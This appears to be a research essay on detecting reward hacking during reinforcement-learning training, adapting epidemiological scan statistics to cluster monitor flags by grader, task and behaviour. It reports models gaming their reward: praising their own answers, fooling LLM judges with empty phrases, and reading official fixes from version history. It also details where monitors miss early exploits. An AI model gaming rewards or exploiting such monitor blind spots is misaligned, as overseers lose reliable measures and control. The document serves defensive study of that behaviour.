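The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. At the sampled rate, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce an exploit every 13 or 14 steps, so plain counting would have been more informative. The trend in the estimates across two early checkpoints was more useful, since it perfectly separated the exploits that later exceeded a rate of 10% from those that didn't. EleutherAI considers this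 an easy test, because it mostly meant telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, and the training was fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The method also needs examples of an exploit, so it may miss one that nobody has thought of.

The reason for the low estimates matters for other monitors too. Of the 56 exploits observed at an early checkpoint, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By a later checkpoint, the figure had fallen to 16.7%. The first exploits looked like accidents, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for intent would be weakest at the start of an outbreak.

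### CHERRL and an agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues, whose models learned to praise their own answers, built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to test detectors against a known onset of exploitation. It gives a judge one known bias, worth up to 0.5 in reward, and records the score with and without that bias. They tried four biases on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Six of the eight runs led to exploitation. In the other two, the model never took up polite closings on VerInstruct or a fixed three-part format on HealthBench, probably because each is rare in that dataset.

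Onset requires two quantities, each averaged over five steps, to reach a minimum. The minimum is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the gap between the two scores, and 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for the share of nearly perfect answers that have the rewarded feature. The share requirement ties the gap to a visible habit, and the gap requirement avoids counting a feature that is merely common, such as "feel free to ask" in medical advice. This rule places onset much earlier than SimHack's rule, which requires exploits to make up half of all rollouts.

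Wang and colleagues then gave the logs to a detection agent, a language model that can open any step, run its own calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bias or the separate scores. It typically compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, counted that feature across the run, and narrowed down the steps where the count rose. For comparison, a fixed monitor used the same language model to judge three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

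| Rewarded feature and dataset | Onset (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closings, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Certain words, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Certain words, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
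| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent detected exploitation in all six runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where exploitation grew slowly, and the agent's estimate for that run still fell within the range. The fixed monitor missed exploitation in three runs, as did a second version that could see the scores. In repeated trials on four of the runs, the fixed monitor's estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent's. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs detected exploitation in all six runs but made larger timing errors than the agent.

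Nobody had told the agent what to look for, so this is good evidence that comparison over time can reveal an unnamed exploit. The agent dated exploits more reliably than it described them. When the model learned to end medical answers with "feel free", one version of the agent called it length inflation and another called it self-praise. The fixed monitor was severely limited because it had only 48 rollouts per run and no memory from one to the next. A monitor that marks every rollout and feeds a running count might do much better, but Wang and colleagues did not try one.

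The agent also had the finished log, including everything after onset, whereas during a live run only the steps before and just after the change are available. In one exploratory trial, an agent using a different model looked at little besides the first and last steps and estimated the onset at step 631, when it was actually at step 116. The bias applied to all prompts in these runs, so they don't test whether the agent can find the prompts where an exploit started. At about five cents per log, though, running the agent regularly on each prompt category would be affordable.

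### What monitor errors do to the count

A monitor has two error rates that matter here: its sensitivity $s$ and its false-positive rate $\varphi$, the share of honest rollouts that it flags. If the true exploitation rate is $p$, the expected flag rate is

$$f = s\,p + \varphi\,(1 - p)$$

With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor flags 5% of rollouts when there is no exploitation. If exploitation then rises to 10% of rollouts, the flag rate rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 10.5%. The flag rate only slightly more than doubles, even though exploitation started from zero, and about 43% of the flags are false.

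A narrower monitor can give a clearer count. The table compares the broader monitor with a hypothetical rule that detects only one specific trick, and so catches 20% of exploits but almost never flags honest work.

| True exploitation rate | Flags per 1,000 rollouts (60% sensitivity, 5% false positives) | Flags per 1,000 rollouts (20% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1 |
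| 1% | 55.5 | 3 |
| 10% | 105 | 21 |

At 1% exploitation, the broad monitor's count rises by 5.5. This is less than the chance variation of about 7 in a count near 50, so any method that uses this count has less power. The narrow rule's count triples, but the rule may not detect a different exploit at all. It therefore makes sense to run narrow rules for known exploits alongside a broad monitor, with a separate count for each.

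A low count from an insensitive monitor is weak evidence of a low rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that detected only about 20% of the defects in an automated customer-transaction system. When the judge flagged one output in ten, a rough correction put the share of defective outputs between 29% and 56%, but the correction could not be applied when the judge flagged none.

The correction comes from solving the equation above for the true rate:

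$$p = \frac{f - \varphi}{s - \varphi}$$

The correction turns the 10.5% back into (0.105 − 0.05)/0.55 = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a sample that people have labeled. For detecting outbreaks, the correction is mostly unnecessary, since constant error rates shrink a rise without moving it to another time or category. Changing error rates are a danger, because if the false-positive rate climbs from 5% to 10.5% without any exploitation, the count is the same as in the example outbreak.

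Such changes are likely, because the monitored model is changing too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model judge the correctness of biology answers from two others. The quantity $s - \varphi$, which determines how much the flag rate moves when the true rate does, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. A rise of ten percentage points in the true rate would therefore raise the flag rate by 5.3 points for one model and 1.8 for the other. The task was grading correctness rather than detecting exploitation, but a model several hundred steps into training may differ from its starting point in ways that matter just as much. The monitor can also lose accuracy during training if its output feeds into the reward, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking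 During RL* (2026).

Someone therefore has to keep checking rollouts by hand, including unflagged ones, because reading only the flagged ones measures precision but doesn't show how many exploits were missed. This is slow. With the 60% monitor and a true rate of 1%, a reader would go through about 240 unflagged rollouts for each missed exploit. Having the same judge vote ten times can't replace these manual checks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

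### A baseline for a changing model

The normal rate would vary even with a perfect monitor. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, exploitation rises with difficulty. Drift in a monitor's judgment cannot explain this rise, because the games contain planted flaws and a program records each use of them.

The baseline may instead fall as the model improves. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. But the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. If training moves to harder tasks as the model improves, both effects apply, and the baseline could rise or fall without any new exploit.

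The change of tasks is the easier part to handle. The analyst sorts each category's prompts by difficulty, estimates a normal flag rate for each level, and adds up the expected cases for the prompts that occur. Suppose a category has 100 rollouts per step, 80 on easy prompts with a normal rate of 1% and 20 on hard prompts with a rate of 6%. The baseline is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 cases. If the curriculum shifts to 40 easy and 60 hard, the baseline becomes 0.4 + 3.6 = 4. Four flags in a step would then be the expected count, even though that is twice the old baseline.

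Difficulty should come from the model's success rate before training. If the analyst kept updating that rate, exploited passes would count as successes, and a hard prompt would be reclassified as easy just when the model had learned to cheat on it. Sorting prompts by difficulty also can't remove all of the variation. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in *SpecBench*'s gaps.

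The normal rate has to come from recent steps so that it follows the model's own improvement, but exploitation that grows slowly then raises the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a flag rate grows by 3% of its value at each step, so that it increases tenfold in 78 steps. It is never more than 1.34 times the average of the previous 20 steps. Leaving a gap of 50 steps between the baseline period and the present raises the ratio to 5.9, but the longer the gap, the more the model's ordinary change also affects the ratio.

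Such slow growth occurred in the CHERRL run with the three-part format, where the share of high-scoring answers with that format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. A short, recent baseline would rise with the share and hide most of the increase, while one frozen beforehand would reveal it. Using both adds little overhead, although a frozen baseline will also raise alarms about harmless changes.

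Control prompts can help to distinguish a real rise in exploitation from a change in false positives. TRACE scores, for example, can rise simply because a model has learned to reason for longer than it needs to. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing the trained model with the initial one on questions that have no loophole, to see how much of the rise comes from longer reasoning. The same idea works for any monitor. If flags double on tasks that the model cannot exploit, the cause is a change in false positives. It is hard to be sure that a task has no loophole, so the control set would probably have to be small and carefully checked.

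The other prompt categories provide a rougher control. If flags in all the others have fallen to two thirds of their baseline, the analyst can lower this category's baseline by a third. A category that still has its usual ten flags is then at 1.5 times the expected number. This adjustment hides any exploit that becomes more common in every category at once, so the analyst also needs a separate chart of the unadjusted total.

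### Why 256 rollouts are not 256 observations

Setting an alarm threshold also requires a measure of how much the count varies when nothing is wrong. The simplest calculation treats rollouts as independent, each with the same chance of being flagged. In a step with 256 rollouts and a normal flag rate of 5%, the expected count is 12.8 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so 24 flags would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected count.

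But those rollouts usually come from far fewer prompts. Wong et al. and Deng et al. both use 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Rollouts for one prompt share its wording, difficulty and any loophole, so they tend to be flagged together. The counts therefore vary more than they would if cases were independent, which is called overdispersion.

Statisticians measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if rollouts for the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ rollouts per prompt, the variance of the count increases by a factor called the design effect:

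$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For 16 rollouts and a correlation of 0.3, $D$ is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. The 256 rollouts then carry as much information as 256/5.5, or about 47, independent ones. The standard deviation of the count rises from 3.5 to 8.2, so 24 flags are only 1.4 standard deviations above normal. Ignoring the correlation would lead to repeated false alarms on ordinary steps.

The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have published this correlation for reward exploitation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular people, reported a similar value of 0.258 with about 20 responses per prompt, so its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The value could well be higher for exploits, because a loophole is either present in a prompt or not.

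Dividing by the design effect is still an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which flag rates vary between prompts. With an average rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, 77% of prompts would be expected to have no flags among their 16 rollouts, compared with 44% if the rollouts were independent. The average is the same, but most of the flags come from a few prompts, so one prompt can have a dozen flags in a normal step.

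Prompts can also resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of choosing 100 math problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates, nearly twelve times the variance. Training environments often generate tasks from templates too, so 16 prompts in a batch may amount to only a few distinct ones. Similarly, in the long sessions of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model that had exploited one game almost always did so again later in the same session, so ten exploited games in one session are closer to one case than to ten.

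An analyst can estimate the total overdispersion from these effects without calculating each one. The estimate is the variance of a category's counts across steps in a quiet stretch of training, divided by the variance that independent rollouts would give. The stretch must include many different prompts, and the estimate may not hold hundreds of steps later.

This adjustment can hide an outbreak, which may begin as a dozen flags on a single prompt. A method that allows for strong correlation will treat those flags as unremarkable, and usually it will be right, since some prompts are flagged every time they appear. The best way to tell is to check the prompt's own history. If the prompt had no flags in the previous pass through the data, a dozen now are worth investigating, even if the count for the whole category is normal. In Deng and colleagues' programming runs, however, this comparison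 means going back 62 steps.

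## What a cluster is when the space consists of prompts

Most outbreaks can't be detected from a single prompt because it yields too few rollouts. If an exploit adds one or two flags on each of fifty prompts, noticing it requires counting the flags across all fifty. Disease surveillance can use geography to decide which cases to count together.

New York's zip code boundaries don't change when people fall ill. Kulldorff and colleagues drew circles around 446 fixed points, ranging in size from a single zip code to a radius of 5 kilometers, so every possible cluster was defined before the first case occurred. Neighbors, who share water and germs, also tend to fall inside the same circle.

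Even on a real map, someone has to choose where to place each case and what shape of cluster to search for. Kulldorff and colleagues searched the same year of diarrhea visits twice, once placing patients at their homes and once at the hospitals they went to. They found two strong signals using homes and six using hospitals, with no matches between the two sets. Circles are also poorly suited to long, narrow outbreaks. Kulldorff and colleagues would not expect them to find an outbreak that ran the length of Manhattan along Broadway, one block deep on each side.

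### What prompts can share

Prompts have no physical location, so the analyst has to look for a common cause that would lead the model to exploit several at once. The best candidate is a shared scoring flaw. If one faulty judge grades forty prompts, a tactic that earns an undeserved high score on one will probably work on many others, whatever their topics.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a flaw when a training run collapsed. The model had begun to write only the opening phrase of a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these empty answers correct. They then tested the judge on five datasets, from general knowledge to competition mathematics, and it accepted one such phrase on 67% to 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some judges' flaws varied more with the subject. Claude 4 accepted a blank answer on none of the general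 questions in one dataset but on 58% of the problems in a mathematics dataset.

Exploitation also requires the model to stumble on a flaw in the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measures this with exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. If the model writes a certain empty phrase in 4% of 256 rollouts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6. In all 12 main runs that led to exploitation, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, though the researchers had planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data to make them common enough. When *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained the same starting models against two related judges, the models exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one.

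Exploitation in those runs occurred only on hard problems, so the natural counterpart of a neighborhood is a set of prompts with the same grader and similar difficulty. An analyst can get both from most training logs, but might also group prompts in other ways.

### Four ways to group prompts

Take a hypothetical run with 10,000 prompts, 40 environments and 6 graders, some of which score prompts in several environments.

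**Environment or grader identity.** Grouping prompts by environment or grader gives 46 candidate clusters, few enough to list on a page. It would catch an exploit that depends on one environment's leftover files, like the finished code in CodeWorld, or on one judge's tendency to reward empty phrases. But if an exploit depends on something a dozen environments share, such as an old container image (the packaged software in which the model runs its code) that leaves a project's future bug fixes readable, its cases would be split among those environments, and each would show only a few extra. Treating every combination of environments as a candidate cluster would solve this, but 40 environments have about a trillion combinations. Subset scanning, a variant of the scan statistic, can search them without trying each one.

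**Combinations of recorded attributes.** Here a cluster is any group of prompts defined by the values of one or more recorded attributes, such as hard Python tasks with access to a command line. Each attribute is either fixed at one value or left open. With 6 graders, 5 programming languages, 3 difficulty levels and 2 settings for tool access, there are 7 × 6 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 503 candidates, excluding the group of all prompts.

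Nobles, Lall and colleagues searched New York's emergency visits in much the same way in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (2022). Each candidate cluster combined a range of ages with one of 25 symptom topics, one hospital or all 53, one gender or both, and a window of one to three hours. There were 12,150 such combinations for each age range.

This definition would catch an exploit that earns reward only on hard prompts with a particular judge, but it would split up one that depends on an unrecorded attribute, such as the old container image. Recording the image version would fix this, but each new attribute multiplies the number of candidates. Eight image versions would raise it from 503 to 4,535.

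**A hierarchy of task types** might divide the prompts into 5 broad types, 25 narrower ones and 250 specific ones, for 280 candidate clusters in all. Tree-based scan statistics test all levels of this tree together, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how widely an exploit applies. The tree would catch an exploit that works on all tasks where the model writes its own evaluation. But it would split up a judge's preference for self-praise, which could affect medical advice, essays and legal summaries on distant branches.

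Software can build the tree. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced large-scale clustering of AI conversations, adapting an approach already used on general text. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its models without staff reading their chats. A language model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. An embedding model turns the answers into lists of numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts these into groups around central points. A language model then names each group, and the system gathers the groups into larger ones, until thousands of narrow clusters sit under a few dozen broad ones.

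On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, a pattern that individual conversations did not reveal. These results are good evidence that software can sort prompts by task, but they don't show whether exploits cluster by task. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with few conversations or accounts. That would have to change for training runs, because a new exploit would start as a small cluster.

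*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to 20,000 sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A language model wrote one short phrase for each session's domain and another for its type of task, and k-means sorted the domains and task types separately into 20 groups each. Crossing the two sets would give 400 combinations, and adding the 40 single groups would bring the total to 440 candidate clusters. Min and colleagues kept undesirable behaviors, such as reporting that tests had passed without running them, in a separate catalog.

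**Neighborhoods in an embedding.** An embedding represents each text as a list of numbers, so similar texts lie close together, and the analyst can draw circles around prompts as Kulldorff and colleagues did around zip codes. Grouping each of the 10,000 prompts with its nearest 1 to 50 neighbors gives 500,000 candidate clusters, many nearly identical. This method would catch a faulty answer key shared by fifty variants of one algebra template, even if nobody had recorded the template. It would separate a chess task from a spreadsheet task even if the same missing check affected both. Closeness in an embedding mostly reflects subject and wording, and the *FailureScope* results give some reason to doubt that exploits group by either.

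### One faulty judge across ten topics

Suppose a run covers ten topics, from law to chemistry, with 1,000 rollouts in each over some window of steps. One judge scores 100 rollouts in every topic, and other graders score the rest. The monitor normally flags 2% of rollouts everywhere. Then the model learns to fool that judge on hard prompts, which make up half of the judge's prompts. The flag rate on the judge's hard prompts rises to 14%, and nothing else changes.

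The table gives the expected counts. The last column allows for 16 rollouts per prompt with a correlation of 0.3, which multiplies the variance by 5.5, as in the earlier example.

| Candidate cluster | Normal cases | Cases now | Standard deviations above normal, independent rollouts | The same, correlated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one topic | 20 | 26 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| All ten topics together | 200 | 260 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
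| All prompts with the faulty judge | 20 | 80 | 13.6 | 5.8 |
| Hard prompts with the faulty judge | 10 | 70 | 19.2 | 8.2 |

Every topic has six extra cases, which is well within ordinary variation. A hierarchy that starts from topics would therefore show no clear rise on any branch. The rise would appear only at the root, where it would look like a general increase and, with correlated rollouts, would be hard to tell from chance. Neighborhoods in an embedding would do no better if they mostly followed topic. Sorting the prompts by judge makes the same 60 extra cases unmistakable.

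Sorting prompts by judge would be the wrong choice for a different exploit. If the model had learned to bluff on chemistry questions under every judge, the rise would be sharp across the chemistry prompts but only slight across each judge's prompts. An analyst who can't predict the flaw has to search several groupings at once and accept the larger number of candidate clusters.

### Clusters of behavior

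All four definitions group the tasks that the model receives. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that instead groups what the model does. They wanted to find misbehavior that nobody had thought to describe. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the official fix in a project's version history, it labeled the lookup a routine step. It identified the lookup as an exploit only after they described the exploit to it.

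The tool splits the transcripts of AI agents into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason, and leaves out names of files, libraries and projects. For example, it describes a search for a particular Django function as searching a codebase for a function definition. An embedding model converts the summaries to numbers, and a projection method uses these to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

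The tool then compares groups of transcripts, which might come from different models or from different sets of tasks. At each point $p$ on the map, it calculates

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions around that point and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value means that the group does something there that the others rarely do. The tool suggests actions from such areas first, and spreads its suggestions over the map so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading the same thing.

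One test used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where a known flaw in an old container image left later fixes readable. Of 4,006 actions by the model iQuest-Coder-V1, 79 (2.0%) consulted the project's history, and these formed a visible cluster in comparison with four other models. The tool also exposed a new flaw in Commit0, which asks agents to rewrite code removed from software libraries but had left that code in the version history. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

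Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer must read to reach the first confirmed exploit. On three benchmarks, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 in the tool's order and 6, 91 and 29 in random order, a 6- to 23-fold reduction. Removing task detail helped most on SWE-bench, where the first exploit came only at position 31 when that detail was left in. These figures measure only how quickly a reviewer finds one example. Under a strict rule, only about one to six of the first twenty suggestions were exploits, so the ranking cannot replace a count of cases.

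The tool also needs a suitable comparison group. In training, a natural choice would be the same prompts at an earlier checkpoint. If every group uses an exploit equally often, the contrast disappears, and a very rare exploit may not form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, not as a statistical test.

A behavior cluster cannot simply replace a prompt cluster in outbreak detection. For prompts graded by one judge, the analyst knows how many rollouts to expect and how many of them the monitor normally flags. A cluster of history lookups contains only history lookups, so its exploit rate is 100% by definition. The two kinds of cluster work well in sequence, when the analyst uses a behavior cluster to define what counts as a case and then uses prompt clusters to locate the cases. A reviewer finds the lookups on the map and writes a narrow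 rule for them, and the monitor then counts matches by environment, grader and difficulty.

The distinction also matters when one exploit replaces another. In three of the four runs of one experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a second exploit emerged 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Counting by behavior would show two outbreaks, while a broad monitor would show one continuous outbreak on the same prompts.

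Other methods group behavior by less visible signs, such as the TRACE scores of Wang, Joshi and colleagues. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses k-means to divide responses into two groups by their gradients, which describe how each response would change the model's weights. An expert then reads samples to decide which group contains the exploits. This step is essential because k-means returns two groups even when every response is honest.

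### Searching behavior and place together

*Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) combines the two kinds of cluster in a single search. The method learns 25 background topics, sets of words that tend to occur together, from a year of patients' complaints from emergency visits. It then learns 25 more from the latest three days while holding the background topics fixed, which pushes the new topics toward whatever the old ones fit poorly. It assigns each complaint to its most likely topic. The method learns topics from all places at once, then uses location to search for a circle of zip codes where one of the new topics is unusually common. With 97 zip codes, up to 30 neighbors, 3 window lengths and 25 topics, it considers 218,250 candidates.

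Maurya and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each outbreak, they used a diagnosis whose cases they had removed from the earlier records. At a rate of one false alarm a month, Semantic Scan detected 92% of the outbreaks after an average of 4.97 days. Three other ways of learning the topics detected 77% to 81% and took more than six days.

Nobles and colleagues built a successor to Semantic Scan. New York health officials rated the clusters that it and a method based on single keywords found in real visits, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 64% of the new system's 500 highest-scoring clusters meaningful, against 49% for the keyword method. Many of the meaningful clusters were not useful, such as the 28 clusters of motor vehicle accidents among the top 200. In a later trial, a version that learned from officials' feedback reported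 3 clusters like those the officials had marked to ignore, while a version without feedback reported 78.

In a training run, the rollouts could be the text and the prompt categories could be the places. A habit like the goblins might then appear as a new topic before anyone thought to count the word. Harmless new habits would appear too, so being able to dismiss them would probably matter as much as it did in New York.

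### Testing a cluster on the data that suggested it

Methods that learn their clusters from recent data can seriously overstate the evidence for an outbreak if they test the clusters on the same data. Suppose that 1,000 prompts get 16 rollouts each, and the monitor flags 5% of rollouts at random, with no exploits present. The ten prompts with the most flags will have about 38 flags in total, compared with the 8 expected from 160 rollouts. A test that assumes the ten prompts were chosen in advance would put the probability of such an excess below one in a trillion. But random flagging will always produce ten prompts like these, and the same ten will have about 8 flags the next time they are sampled.

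The choice of a setting can also introduce the error. Zhong and colleagues compared Hodoscope with a standard clustering program and deliberately gave the program an unfair advantage by using the known exploits to choose its minimum cluster size. The best size was 128 on Commit0, 256 on another benchmark and 2 on SWE-bench. An analyst who tried several sizes and kept the most striking result would be selecting in the same way, but unintentionally.

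The simplest remedy is to fix the clusters before looking at any flags. The analyst can group prompts by environment, grader or recorded attribute, or by an embedding of their text, which doesn't depend on what the model did. The analyst still has to correct for the number of candidate clusters, and a fixed list can miss a grouping that nobody foresaw.

Another remedy is to repeat the whole search on simulated data, as Kulldorff and colleagues did with 999 sets of shuffled dates. If a method learns its clusters from the data, each repetition has to include that learning. Semantic Scan took about 271 seconds to process the Pennsylvania records, so 999 repetitions would take about 75 hours on the same machine.

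Hodoscope would take less compute to test this way, because the analyst could shuffle whole transcripts between groups without redoing the summaries and embeddings. But a significant result would only mean that the groups behave differently, and two models, or two checkpoints of one model, may differ for harmless reasons.

The analyst can also split the data, finding clusters in one part and testing them in another. Min and colleagues reserved 10,000 sessions from each agent program to discover behaviors and built their benchmarks from the other 232,557. If the cluster follows a rule, such as hard prompts with a certain judge, the data should be split by prompt, so that one odd prompt can't influence both parts. Splitting leaves fewer cases in each part.

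Analysts of a training run can avoid that problem by collecting new data from the same point in training, whereas epidemiologists cannot collect new data from a past week. An analyst who suspects ten prompts can load the saved checkpoint and sample 16 new rollouts for each. These 160 rollouts are fewer than many runs use in a single step, and they played no part in the choice of prompts. If the flag rate is still high, the analyst can sample the same prompts from an older checkpoint to find out whether the high rate is new.

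## Scan statistics: finding a cluster whose location is unknown

An analyst with a list of candidate clusters still has to decide which of them, if any, contains an outbreak. In a scan, the analyst scores each candidate by how far its cases exceed the expected count, then compares the highest score with the highest scores that chance produces in equally large searches. Martin Kulldorff published the best-known version in 1997. Many later versions keep this procedure but change the source of the expected counts or the list of candidates.

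### Kulldorff's score

Suppose the monitor flags $C$ rollouts (cases) over a window of training steps. A cluster's expected number of cases, $e$, is its share of the baseline times $C$. For example, a cluster with 10% of the baseline has $e = 26$ when $C = 260$. If the cluster actually has $c$ cases, the other prompts have $C - c$, against an expected $C - e$.

The derivation in Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, compares how probable these counts are with and without a cluster. It treats them as Poisson counts, the usual model for independent rare events. Without a cluster, the mean is $e$ inside and $C - e$ outside. With one, the means are $qe$ and $r(C - e)$, where the multiplier $q$ is larger than $r$. The log-probability of a Poisson count $c$ with mean $m$ is $c \ln m - m$ plus a constant, so with a cluster the total is

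$$c \ln(qe) - qe + (C-c)\ln\big(r(C-e)\big) - r(C-e)$$

The analyst doesn't know $q$ and $r$, and therefore uses the values that make the data most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $c/q = e$, or $q = c/e$. In the same way, $r = (C-c)/(C-e)$. With these values the two subtracted terms add up to $C$. They also add up to $C$ when there is no cluster, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one log-probability from the other. What remains is Kulldorff's score:

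$$c \ln\frac{c}{e} + (C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-e}$$

The score is 0 if $c$ is no larger than $e$, because we search only for excesses. The score is a natural logarithm, so a score of 3 means that the data are about 20 times as probable with the best-fitting cluster as with no cluster.

In the earlier example of a faulty judge, the monitor flagged 260 rollouts across ten topics. Prompts with that judge made up 10% of the baseline, so 26 of the flagged rollouts were expected to come from them, but 80 did. The first term is 80 ln(80/26) = 89.9 and the second is 180 ln(180/234) = −47.2, for a score of 42.7. Each topic also made up 10% of the baseline but had the expected 26 flagged rollouts, so every topic scores 0.

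### Correcting for the size of the search

To find out how high a score chance can produce, a program scatters the 260 cases at random over the prompts, in proportion to the baseline, repeats the entire search on this artificial data, and records only the best score. It usually does this 999 times. If the real score ranks $R$th among the real and simulated scores together, then with $S$ simulations

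$$p = \frac{R}{S+1}$$

A real score that ranks third out of 1,000 has a $p$-value of 0.003. Because every simulation includes the same search, the comparison accounts for the number of candidates and the overlap between them.

If cases are independent, the probability that a particular cluster reaches a score of $s$ by chance is at most $e^{-s}$ (the Chernoff bound, where $e$ is about 2.718). With $m$ candidates, the probability that any of them does so is at most $m e^{-s}$. To keep this below 5%, the score must reach 6.8 with 46 candidates, 9.2 with 503, and 16.1 with 500,000. A list about ten thousand times as long therefore needs a score only a little more than twice as high. Simulation usually gives a lower threshold, because overlapping candidates tend to score high together.

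All of this depends on the simulated data varying as much as real data do. Neill checked this on health records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, without adding any outbreaks. A correct test at the 5% level should have raised an alarm on about 5% of days. The Poisson methods came close to that rate for emergency visits, but for sales of thermometers and of cough and fever medicine, the methods raised alarms on 11% to 57% of days.

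Neill therefore recommends setting the threshold from past daily maximums instead of simulations where enough history exists. For one false alarm a month, the simplest version of Kulldorff's score required a threshold of 7.3 on the emergency visit data and 25.0 on the cough medicine data, so a threshold borrowed from another dataset could be badly wrong.

Neill advises collecting at least a year of history, but a training run has no real equivalent. A few hundred steps without an outbreak might provide a threshold, but the model will have changed by the time the analyst uses it. Rollouts of the same prompt also tend to be flagged together, and scattering flags one by one in a simulation removes this pattern. A better simulation would shuffle whole prompts, keeping each one's 16 rollouts together.

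### Time windows and repeated searches

The analyst doesn't know when an outbreak began either, so Kulldorff's method for ongoing surveillance tries several time windows for each candidate, all ending on the latest day. On a map, a circle and a time window together form a cylinder. Kulldorff and colleagues tried windows of one to seven days in New York. Trying windows of one to seven steps for 503 groups of prompts would give 3,521 combinations.

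Short windows are best for detecting sudden jumps, and long ones for small rises that last. Suppose a small category normally has 10 flags per step and now has 14. The score is about 0.7 for a one-step window and 5.0 for a seven-step window, because multiplying both the observed and expected counts by seven multiplies the score by seven.

Repeating the search every day creates more chances for false alarms. The usual measure is the recurrence interval, the average time between chance signals at least as strong as the one observed. For daily searches it is $1/p$ days, so a $p$-value of 0.05 corresponds to one false alarm every 20 days and 0.0027 to one a year. Searching at each of 1,000 training steps would produce an expected 50 false alarms at the 5% level, and reducing that to one would require a threshold of 0.001. This is also the smallest $p$-value that 999 simulations can give, so distinguishing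 strong signals from very strong ones requires more simulations.

The extra simulations may not all be necessary. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2018) describes fitting a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maximums, to a smaller set of simulated scores. In some tests, this worked as well as the full set of simulations while using a tenth as many.

Recurrence intervals are hard to interpret because searches on consecutive days share most of their data. Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues (2008), in *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring*, give an example from Massachusetts. On August 7, 2005, a scan found seven cases of rash in one zip code over six days, compared with an expected 0.04. Similar signals followed on the next three days, each with a recurrence interval of 2.7 years, although the zip code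 had no new cases on August 8 and the count in the window then fell. One bad batch in a training run could similarly trigger several alarms in a row.

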